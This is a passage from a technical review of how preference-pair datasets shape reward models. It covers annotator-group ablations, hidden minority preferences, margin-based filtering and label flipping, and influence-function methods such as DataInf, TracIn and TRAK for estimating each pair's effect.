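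Liu and colleagues then tested what human annotators needed to label well. The same annotators labelled three different subsets with a similar mix of tasks. For the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also had AI-written notes on what a good response to the prompt should contain. For the third, they followed a full protocol that included search engines and AI assistants, but they still made the final decision. From a starting score of 71.0, the three subsets led to scores of 71.4, 72.1 and 74.2. Beforehand, Liu and colleagues had trained a model on each subset and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points, which shows roughly how much the score varies when only the choice of pairs changes. The gain of 0.4 from unaided human labels is within that variation, so it can't be distinguished from zero, but the gain of 3.2 from the full protocol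 is well above it. The result also complicates the comparison between human and AI labels, because the best human labels came from people who had AI systems to help them.

### When accuracy misses a minority

Removing a dataset removes its prompts and responses as well as its labels. Different annotators often judge the same responses, so removing a group of them may leave all the prompts in place and change only how many people chose each response. Pairwise accuracy can stay the same despite this change.

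Take the earlier example in which 80% of people prefer response A and 20% prefer response B. A reward model trained on everyone's labels predicts A with probability 0.80 and has an expected loss of 0.50. Now remove the minority. All the remaining labels favour A, and training pushes the prediction towards certainty, say to 0.99. On the labels of the whole population, the expected loss becomes

$$-0.8\ln 0.99 - 0.2\ln 0.01 = 0.93$$

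Both models choose A, so both are 80% accurate. But the average loss nearly doubles, to more than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 0.5. The loss falls from 0.22 to 0.01 for the majority and rises from 1.61 to 4.61 for the minority.

Removing a group changes accuracy only if the group was large enough to decide which response won. If 80% of people belong to a majority group that splits 60 to 40 in favour of A, and the whole minority prefers B, then 52% of all people prefer B. Without the minority's data, the model predicts A, and accuracy falls to 48%. Accuracy drops by only four points on pairs where the prediction reverses like this, and it doesn't change on the others.

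Many developers remove minority judgments without running an ablation. When several people judge the same pair, these developers keep only the majority's choice, so the training data look the same as if the people who disagreed had never taken part.

Average accuracy also hides large differences between groups. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on the pooled preferences in two benchmarks. On Personal-LLM, the model was 87.9% accurate for users with common preferences and 56.7% accurate for users with rare ones. On DSP, accuracy was 78.8% for common preference styles and 31.5% for rare ones. The overall averages of 83.2% and 71.7% imply that rare preferences made up about 15% of the test data in both benchmarks. At that share, if accuracy for the smaller group fell by another ten points, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

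The 31.5% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model usually predicts the majority's choice for the minority too. Removing the minority's training pairs could hardly lower this accuracy much further. The leave-one-out effect would therefore be small, but that wouldn't mean the minority's pairs contain nothing to learn. When Zhao and colleagues gave a model information about each user and trained it to imitate specialised models for each group, accuracy for rare preferences rose to about 75% on both benchmarks. Accuracy for common preferences rose by three points on Personal-LLM and stayed the same on DSP.

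### Training on one group at a time

Few experiments have compared reward models trained on the judgements of different demographic groups. In the closest recent one, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly with DPO and evaluated their responses. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a shared pool of responses to prompts related to gender. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, which rules out differences in topic and amount of data, and was repeated on seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

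Models trained on women's ratings wrote responses that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on one group's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, nor did training on its emotional awareness ratings significantly change toxicity.

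These effects are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. The group with the stricter ratings led to the higher-scoring model every time. For example, women rated the same responses as more toxic than men did. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the models, so a higher score means closer to that judge's standard, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A model trained on a group whose standard differs from the judge's would score lower even if it had learned that group's preferences perfectly.

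Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of removing disagreement from the data. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 22.9 for averaging each response's ratings, 15.8 for taking the majority rating, and 3.9 for using only responses with unanimous ratings. The unanimous result exaggerates the value of disagreement, because raters disagreed on 85% of the responses and so that dataset was much smaller. Having fewer ratings probably doesn't explain the majority result, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all.

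A model that does badly on a group after that group's labels are removed may do so because the group is harder to predict. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained classifiers on one demographic category's labels at a time and tested each classifier on the labels of the others. The classifiers predicted the labels of some groups, including women, White people and people over 38, better than those of others, possibly regardless of whose labels they were trained on. Differences in the amount of data or in how much the members of a group agree may explain this. A further control is to test every combination of training and test groups and check whether accuracy on a group falls more when its own labels are removed than when another group's are.

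*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts with crowdworkers in two datasets, including MultiPref, which was designed to include judgements from both. The two groups disagree about many individual items, but they rank the language models under evaluation in exactly the same order in both datasets, because disagreements about single items can cancel out in an average over many. Crowdworkers, who are cheaper, may therefore be good enough for choosing the best of a few language models, but a reward model learns from the individual labels, where the two groups still disagree.

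### More people, or more agreement?

The number of annotators can matter as well as which groups they belong to. The earlier finding that WildReward benefits from more users comes from two series of training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other at every size. Because the compared sets are the same size, the amount of data can't explain the benefit, but the variety of prompts might. In the sets with fewer users, each person contributes ten times as many examples on average and probably returns to the same topics, so the prompts are likely to be less varied.

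*PrefMoE* (2026) found the opposite in simulated control tasks, where preferences are used to train a system to move. When the number of annotators grew from 10 to 100 but the total number of preference pairs stayed fixed, several methods that learn a single reward did worse. The paper's own model, which can send different kinds of preference to different parts of the network, performed about the same throughout. The paper's explanation is that more annotators bring conflicting criteria, which a single reward can't satisfy together.

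The two results may be compatible. New chat users bring new prompts, and that variety may help a reward model more than the users' disagreements hurt it. New annotators who judge the same kind of task mainly add disagreement. If so, removing half of the annotators could hurt a reward model for general chat but help one for a narrow task. An experiment that varied the number of people while keeping the prompts fixed would test this on language tasks.

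Researchers can't test the effect of removing particular annotators if a dataset doesn't record who labelled each pair. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's HH dataset, which comes from about 115 annotators, lacks this information. PRISM, a later dataset, has more than 1,500 annotators and includes their demographic details, and Community Alignment has 3,196 annotators.

### Is it a mistake to leave a group out?

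An ablation can measure how removing a group of annotators changes the reward model, but whether that change is a loss depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the people the system will affect.

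In the example with the 80% majority, these roles lead to different conclusions. If the annotators stand in for the developers, the 20% who chose B have probably misread the developers' wishes, and removing them does no harm. If the question is factual and most annotators are more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's answer is more reliable than any one person's, and a prediction close to 0.99 may be justified. If the aim is to record what a community thinks, the correct prediction is 0.80. For annotators who have authority, Coyne regards majority rule as a natural starting point but argues that fairness may call for giving a minority group extra weight. The developer has to decide which role the annotators have before running the ablation, because the test set's labels can also come from the majority alone or from everyone.

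## Can simple scores pick out the preference pairs that help or harm?

An ablation can test a data source that someone has already identified, but using ablations to find the harmful pairs among 100,000 would take too much compute. Many developers therefore give every pair a score that is quick to compute, sort the dataset by it, and remove or correct the pairs at one end. The usual score is the pair's margin, which is the reward a trained model gives the chosen response minus the reward it gives the rejected one. Training pushes every pair's margin up, so a pair whose margin is still negative afterwards conflicts with what the model learned from the rest of the data. Computing the margin doesn't require retraining the model for each pair or having a target set.

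### Preference strength

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the same data differently each time. They called the average of each pair's ten margins its preference strength. The standard deviation of the margins shows how much the models disagree about the pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

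In one pair with a strength of 9.16, the preferred response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other offers to supply it. In a pair with a strength of 0.003, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind. To test whether low strength means the label is wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of 500 pairs near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

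They then cut the training set into ten equal slices by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two weakest slices did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six models were much better, although the one trained on the strongest slice was not the best. Flipping the labels in the two weakest slices turned them into useful training data.

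The factor $1-2e$ from the formula for flipped labels explains why. Judging by GPT-4's verdicts, the share of wrong labels, $e$, is about 0.84 for the very weakest pairs. This makes the factor about −0.68, so a model trained on them learns the reverse of the true preferences. Flipping every label changes the factor to about +0.68, but flipping helps only if more than half of the labels in the slice are wrong.

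On the strongest slice, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned surface patterns. A simple cue, such as whether a response refuses, can separate many strong pairs. Once the cue gives large margins on all those pairs, the slope of the loss is close to zero and the model learns little else. Label smoothing, which trains towards a probability below 1, improved the results. With a target of 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises beyond it.

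### Flipping can help even when no label is wrong

Mistakes in the weakest fifth of the data would explain these results, but sincere labels could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one response in every pair, and that a single person labels each pair. A fifth of the labels then record a minority's real choice. A reward model that has learned the majority's view gives these pairs negative margins. A new model trained only on them learns the minority's view and is 20% accurate on held-out labels. Flipping the labels before training raises its accuracy to 80%, even though every label was sincere. In the full dataset, flipping them would leave accuracy unchanged but push the predicted probability from 0.80 towards 1, which is as harmful as removing the minority's labels.

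Another result from the same study fits this reading. Models trained on the full dataset with flipped or softened labels were steadier when tested on GPT-4's labels, and Wang and colleagues judged them better overall. But models trained without these corrections did better on the annotators' held-out labels. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to noise. However, random mistakes in training labels can't help a model predict random mistakes in other labels. If the suspect labels improved predictions on new pairs, they must have contained something the annotators shared, whether a preference or a bias. Whether the corrections improved the reward model therefore depends on whether it is supposed to predict the annotators' labels or GPT-4's.

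### Do strong pairs beat random ones?

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also used HH-RLHF. It compared the pairs with the largest margins against random subsets of the same size, keeping between 40% and 100% of the training pairs. Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs was similar for the selected and random subsets. The selected subsets did improve "calibrated accuracy", the average probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. Despite its name, this measures confidence in the right answers rather than calibration, and it can rise simply because the margins grow.

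The language models trained with these reward models did improve. The table shows the percentage of their responses that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's preferred ones, for the best subset size of each kind.

| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

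For Mistral, a random 60% of the data beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, so differences of that size may be noise. The selected subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points, which is less likely to be noise. Part of the gain may come from the scale of the rewards, though, because larger margins weigh more against the penalty for drifting from the original model unless the training procedure rescales them. Results generally fell with less than about half of the pairs, and the researchers suggest that the reward model had then learned too simple a preference.

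Their theoretical argument for discarding weak pairs is less convincing. It compares the loss on a single label with the expected loss over many labels of the same pair. For a pair with margin $m$ and predicted probability $p$, the two differ by $(1-p)m$. Lin and colleagues average the square of this difference and split the average into one factor for $p$ and another for $m$. This treats $p$ and $m$ as independent, although the Bradley–Terry model determines $p$ from $m$. The difference is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.28 near a margin of 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3. By this measure, moderate preferences are the most harmful, and close calls do no harm.

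The score also uses the size of the margin and ignores its sign, so a pair with a margin of −5.86, one of the likely labelling errors in *Secrets of RLHF*, would rank among the best.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, scored pairs by their loss over several passes through HH-RLHF. They called the half with the lowest average loss robust, the half with the highest non-robust, and the half whose loss varied most ambiguous, so the last overlaps with the other two. They trained a reward model on each half and used it to train a language model. In comparisons for helpfulness, the language model from the robust half won 40.7% and lost 21.6%, while the one from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. The model from the non-robust half won 20.3% and lost 30.0%, and the one from the ambiguous half lost by the widest margin, with 25.3% wins and 47.4% losses. They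 didn't test a random half, but HH-RLHF's flat learning curve suggests that one would have done about as well as the full dataset. For harmlessness, even the language model from the non-robust half won more often than it lost (34% against 20%), so that half can't consist mostly of reversed labels.

### What a low margin can mean

A pair can have a low margin because its label is wrong, because the two responses are about equally good, because the annotator has an unusual but valid preference, or because the pair is too hard for the model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have had no preference until the task made them choose. The right treatment depends on the cause. For instance, flipping the label fixes a mislabeled pair but corrupts a hard pair that was labeled correctly.

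The clearest way to test whether a score finds wrong labels is to add some deliberately. Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, then took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model. Of these pairs, 78% had flipped labels, compared with 40% in a random selection. With their own method, the share rose to 83%. The loss therefore detects random errors well. Real errors are probably harder to detect, because people presumably make most of them on close calls, where the model also gives the two responses similar scores.

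Repeated labelling can distinguish close calls from wrong labels, because votes should split on a close call but go almost entirely against a wrong label. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, its verdicts were unanimous on fewer than 40% of pairs and it agreed with the original label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest margins, its verdicts were unanimous on more than half of the pairs and agreement with the label was 83%. Small-margin pairs thus include both close calls and apparent errors. However, twelve verdicts from one model measure that model's consistency, not how many people would disagree.

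Finding real disagreement requires several annotators for each pair. In two datasets that have them, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed in substance on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In a sample that the researchers read closely, the most common cause was that people wanted different amounts of detail. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements, respectively.

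Bradley–Terry models gave similar margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, so small margins did not reveal disagreement. Even when most annotators had called a pair a tie, models trained on majority labels gave the chosen response an average probability of about 0.66. Removing low-margin pairs therefore leaves many disputed ones in the data. The spread across ten reward models cannot replace labels from several annotators, because all ten can learn the same majority view and give similar scores. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, trained on every annotator's label, was better at identifying the disputed pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise trains on the share of annotators who chose each response.

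Some methods exclude valid minority preferences by definition. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts annotators as disagreeing only when they prefer the same response by different amounts, and treats a reversed preference as an error. Keeping opposite preferences apart can have a practical benefit, because Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of them tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

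The evidence on hard pairs comes from language models trained with DPO. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on one half of the data and used them to score the other half, so no model had seen the labels it was scoring. Dropping the 40 to 50% of pairs with the highest loss improved all four language models they tested. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully labelled dataset did not help, which suggests that most of those labels were right. This doesn't conflict with the flipping result on HH-RLHF, because that dataset is much noisier and only its weakest fifth was flipped.

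Gao and colleagues also varied model size and found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. A larger model should gain nothing from a wrong label or a choice between two equally good responses, so some of the pairs that harmed the small model were probably correct but too hard for it. The evidence covers only three sizes of one model family, with curves fitted to ten runs each, but it suggests that a list of harmful pairs made for one model may not suit a larger one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) even selects difficult pairs, those with a small implicit margin, for training.

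### When the scorer shares the data's bias

A model that scores its own training data tends to give better scores to pairs that fit what it has already learned. If it then trains only on those pairs, it reinforces its early mistakes. To reduce this problem, Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained two reward models side by side, with each selecting the low-loss pairs for the other. They also sorted the data so that both models trained on easy pairs first. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent for 3-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF.

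| Training method | Original labels | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Model drops pairs by its own loss | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Easy pairs first, nothing dropped | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| Each model drops pairs for the other | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Easy pairs first, each model drops pairs for the other | 77.6 | 74.4 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, a model that filtered its own data did about four points worse than one that only reordered its data. This disadvantage disappeared when the other model chose which pairs to drop. On the original labels, the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF's test set from 68.1% to 72.4%. This counts against the idea that most high-loss pairs in HH-RLHF record preferences worth keeping, although the reordering may account for part of the gain.

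Two models trained on the same dataset can still learn the same biases from it. For example, the WildReward model trained without the 572 corrected refusals usually scored answers above refusals, so if the developers had used it to look for bad labels, it would probably have flagged most of the corrections as errors. The ten-model average in *Secrets of RLHF* has the same weakness, because averaging cancels the effects of shuffling but not a bias that all ten models learned.

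### Scores based on the responses

A score computed without the labels can't simply reflect the majority's view. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two responses in each pair are, using a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They trained some reward models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and others on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy than the random ones for the model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more. One possible reason is that larger models can learn from small differences in wording. For example, the two short sentences about Schrödinger's cat have a high similarity because they differ by only one word, but that word determines which sentence is correct.

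Dissimilar responses usually differ in several ways at once, and the label doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, address this for synthetic pairs, which they generate around a written criterion. A language model scores each response from 1 to 10 on the criterion, and then scores its overall quality in a separate call that leaves the criterion out. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between the two responses on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in overall quality, the attribution ratio is

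$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

In one example, the criterion is whether a response gives varied ways of saying "thank you for your help". The preferred response scores 9 on the criterion and 10 overall, and the other scores 5 and 9. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1. If the gaps were 2 and 5, the ratio would be 0.4, and the method would reject the pair because 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.6.

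A high ratio doesn't rule out other causes. The preferred list in the example is also about twice as long, so its extra point for overall quality may come from its length. The ratio also equals 1 whenever the criterion gap is at least as large as the overall gap, so it can't rank such pairs against one another.

Wang and colleagues used the selected pairs to train language models with DPO. When they selected pairs without the attribution ratio, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 35.0 to 31.3 on an instruction-following test and from 47.9 to 46.7 on a legal test. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference could easily be noise. They trained no separate reward model, so the ratio's effect on one is still unknown.

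## How can a preference pair's effect be estimated without retraining?

Influence functions estimate how a pair affects the reward model's predictions on other pairs, which none of the simple scores measures. A mislabelled pair can have a very negative margin, for example, but do little damage if a hundred similar pairs are labelled correctly. Influence functions estimate the effect from the slope of the target loss with respect to the pair's weight. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s for much smaller models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks.

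### From a pair's weight to the target loss

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss of training pair $i$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the reward model. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the sum of these losses. Now multiply the loss of pair $i$ by a weight $w$ and leave every other pair at a weight of 1. Each value of $w$ has its own best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta(w)$. At these parameters the total loss is at a minimum, so the gradients cancel:

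$$\sum_{j \neq i} \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta(w)) + w\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(w)) = 0$$

If $w$ rises slightly, pair $i$ pulls a little harder, and the parameters have to move until the gradients cancel again. Differentiating the equation at $w = 1$ shows how far they move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The target loss $L$ depends on $w$ only through the parameters, so the chain rule gives the influence of pair $i$:

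$$I_i = \frac{dL}{dw} = -\nabla L^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

A positive influence means that a pair is harmful, and a negative influence means that it is helpful, as in the study by Min and colleagues. This sign convention applies throughout, although several of the methods below originally used the opposite sign. Removing the pair lowers $w$ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the target loss is $-I_i$.

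For a reward model, the gradient of a pair's loss is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i = -(1-p_i)\left(\nabla r_i^{+} - \nabla r_i^{-}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, $m_i$ is the margin, and $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The loss of a target pair $t$ has a gradient of the same form, so the influence of pair $i$ on pair $t$ is

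$$I_i = -(1-p_t)(1-p_i)\;\nabla m_t^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_i$$

A training pair therefore has a large influence when the reward model predicts both pairs poorly and raising one margin also moves the other. If the margins rise together, the influence is negative, which means the training pair helps. Flipping the training label reverses the sign and replaces $1-p_i$ with $p_i$. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the flip raises that factor from 0.1 to 0.9, so the wrong label would do nine times as much harm as the correct label does good.

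The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If many pairs constrain the parameters in some direction, the loss curves steeply there, and one more pair can't move the parameters far. Suppose two pairs have gradients of the same length, but the first concerns email drafting, like thousands of others, and the second concerns a rare language. If the loss curves 100 times more steeply along the first gradient, the email pair moves the parameters one hundredth as far. Leaving out the inverse Hessian can even give the estimated effect the wrong sign. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

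### Ten comparisons of the same two responses

Removing a pair changes its weight by a large amount, so the estimate is usually somewhat wrong. A model with one parameter illustrates the size of the error. Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, eight prefer A and two prefer B, and the only parameter is the gap between the two rewards. The best fit gives A a probability of 0.8, so the gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The curvature of the total loss at that gap is $10 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$.

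A vote for A has a gradient of −0.2, so the formula predicts that removing it lowers the gap by $0.2/1.6 = 0.125$. A vote for B has a gradient of 0.8, so removing it should raise the gap by $0.8/1.6 = 0.5$. Refitting gives the true gap, which is $\ln 3.5$ after removing a vote for A (seven votes against two) and $\ln 8$ after removing a vote for B (eight against one).

| Removed vote | Influence estimate | Estimate with corrected curvature | True change in the gap |
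|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight for A | −0.125 | −0.139 | −0.134 |
| One of two for B | +0.500 | +0.556 | +0.693 |

The estimate is 6% too small for the vote for A and 28% too small for the vote for B. One reason is that the formula uses the curvature of all ten votes, 1.6, but removing a vote also removes its share, 0.16. Dividing by the remaining 1.44 gives the third column. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this correction for general use. The correction multiplies each estimate by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the share of the curvature that the example itself supplies, here 0.1. This share can be much larger in a model with more parameters than training examples. In the paper's tests on logistic regression, ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect of removing data, including a mislabelled image, and the rescaled version was much closer.

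The correction is the same for both votes, but the formula's error is larger for the dissenting vote because the curvature also depends on the gap. Removing a vote for A moves the gap towards zero, where the curvature of the remaining nine votes rises from 1.44 to 1.56 and slows the change. Removing a vote for B moves the gap away from zero, where the curvature falls from 1.44 to 0.89, so the gap grows further than the starting curvature suggests. The dissenting vote also has a gradient four times as large, which takes the model further from the point where the formula measured the curvature. With nine votes for A and one for B, the formula predicts that removing the dissenting vote raises the gap by 1, but the gap has no upper limit because nine unanimous votes keep raising it for as long as training continues.

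These changes in the gap matter only through their effect on the target loss. If 90% of the people in the target set prefer A, the slope of the average target loss is $0.1 \times 0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = -0.1$. A vote for A is then helpful, with an influence of −0.0125, and a vote for B is harmful, with an influence of +0.05. Removing a vote for B is predicted to lower the target loss by 0.05, but it actually lowers it by 0.036. The gap moves further than predicted, which would make the drop larger, but the target loss flattens out as the predicted probability of A approaches 0.9, which shrinks the drop by more.

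If the target set splits 80 to 20, as the training votes do, the slope is zero and every vote has zero influence, even though the model learned only from those votes. In general, the influences of all the training pairs add up to zero whenever training has reached a minimum of the summed loss, because the gradients cancel there. In the example, eight votes that each raise the gap by 0.125 balance two that each lower it by 0.5. Influence therefore can't divide the reward model's total performance among the pairs, though it can rank them.

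### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries, far too many to store when $d$ is in the billions. Studies of reward models reduce $d$ with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weight matrices and add the product of two thin matrices to each one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072. Min and colleagues trained 42 million adapter parameters in a model with 8 billion parameters, but the full Hessian for the adapter parameters would still take up about seven petabytes.

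The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the target gradient, which is the vector $x$ that solves $Hx = \nabla L$. Multiplying $H$ by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require computing $H$ itself. The method of conjugate gradients starts from $x = 0$ and uses one such multiplication per step to choose a direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. An exact solution can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The influence of each training pair is then minus the dot product of $x$ and the pair's gradient, so the slow step, solving for $x$, is needed only once for each target.

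Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied this method to a reward model with a billion parameters, 1.2 million of them in adapters, and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They added 0.01 to each diagonal entry of $H$, a step called damping that keeps the equation solvable where the loss is flat. They solved the equation separately for each of 100 target pairs and averaged the resulting influences. Since the formula is linear in the target gradient, solving the equation once for the average gradient should give the same ranking, apart from sampling noise.

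Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid the repeated steps with two substitutions. They first replace the Hessian with the average of $v_j v_j^\top$, where $v_j$ is the gradient of training example $j$. This is accurate when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. In the ten-vote example, the squared gradients add up to $8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.6$, exactly the curvature. They then invert each term separately and average the results, instead of inverting the average:

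$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j v_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left(v_j v_j^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping. Each inverse on the right has a short exact formula, so the whole calculation reduces to dot products between gradients. The two sides are not equal, however. With one parameter and two terms of 1 and 3, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.67. The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, which is why the method suits small adapters.

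Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with direct matrix inversion on a small language model. On one dataset of sentence pairs, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the directly computed scores, compared with 0.50 for a plain dot product of gradients and 0.45 for LiSSA, an older iterative method that often failed to converge. At a correlation of 0.64, the two methods still rank many pairs differently. The directly computed scores were also approximate, since they used the gradient products in place of the Hessian and treated each layer separately. On another dataset, computing 4,500 scores took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and more than three hours with direct inversion.

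Another common substitute, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, leaves out the curvature of the margins themselves. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) explains that the formula then approximates, roughly, the effect of starting from the trained model and changing one example's weight while penalising changes in the model's other predictions. This effect can differ from that of leaving the example out and retraining from scratch.

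Storage is also a problem, because DataInf needs the dot product of every training gradient with many others. Each gradient in the study by Min and colleagues takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 of them would need 15.6 terabytes. The researchers compressed each gradient to 256 KB by shuffling its 42 million numbers, multiplying each one by +1 or −1 at random, dividing the list into 65,536 equal bins and adding up the numbers in each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs, so in the dot product of two compressed gradients, matching entries keep their original product, since $(-1)^2 = 1$, while the products of mismatched entries have random signs and tend to cancel.

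For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours because it had to compute the gradients twice instead of storing them. The compressed version found biased labels about equally well. Trying another target set also takes little extra computation, because the training gradients are already stored.

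Zhang and colleagues, who studied small language models trained with DPO, replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, which reduces influence to a dot product of gradients. Scoring 5,000 pairs against 3,000 target pairs still took almost ten hours for a model with a billion parameters. They then tried two scores that need no gradients. The first is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the target set. If training on the target set lowers the pair's loss, the pair probably agrees with the target set. The second is the implicit margin. Computing both scores took five minutes, not counting the time to train the copy. In a single comparison for each score, the loss difference correlated with the dot product at 0.77 and the margin at 0.67. But the training and target pairs came from the same dataset, UltraFeedback. The margin doesn't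 depend on the target set, so it can't track influence on two target sets that favour opposite things.

### TracIn and TRAK

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which adds up a pair's effect over the course of training, whereas influence functions describe the end of training. Each time training uses an example, the parameters take a small step, and the target loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the target's gradient. TracIn adds up these reductions, so its scores are positive for helpful examples and need a minus sign to match the convention here. In practice it uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step, which may make it less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. TracIn needs no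 Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. In its ideal form, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the target loss during training, whereas influences add up to zero. Removing one of two identical pairs may change almost nothing, so each has little influence, but TracIn counts the steps that each one caused. However, TracIn's scores for conflicting labels can keep growing after the model has settled. In the ten-vote example, every further pass through the data adds to the scores for A and subtracts from those for B, although the gap no longer changes. Unlike metagradient methods, TracIn also ignores how an early step alters later gradients.

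*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the trained network with a logistic regression, for which a good leave-one-out formula has existed since 1981. It treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, so the gradients of the output serve as the input data. For a reward model, the natural output would be the margin, because the Bradley–Terry model is already a logistic regression on margins. TRAK shortens the gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves their dot products, then scores every training example using the 1981 formula without its correction for the example's own curvature. To reduce the effect of random seeds and duplicates, it combines the results from several models trained on random subsets. It then sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples.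 A positive score means that the example raises the output, so the example is helpful when the output is a target pair's margin. TRAK still requires some retraining, but of only a handful of models rather than the thousands needed to fit the scores directly to retraining results. Park and colleagues tested it on image and language models, not on reward models.

### Can influence find biased labels?

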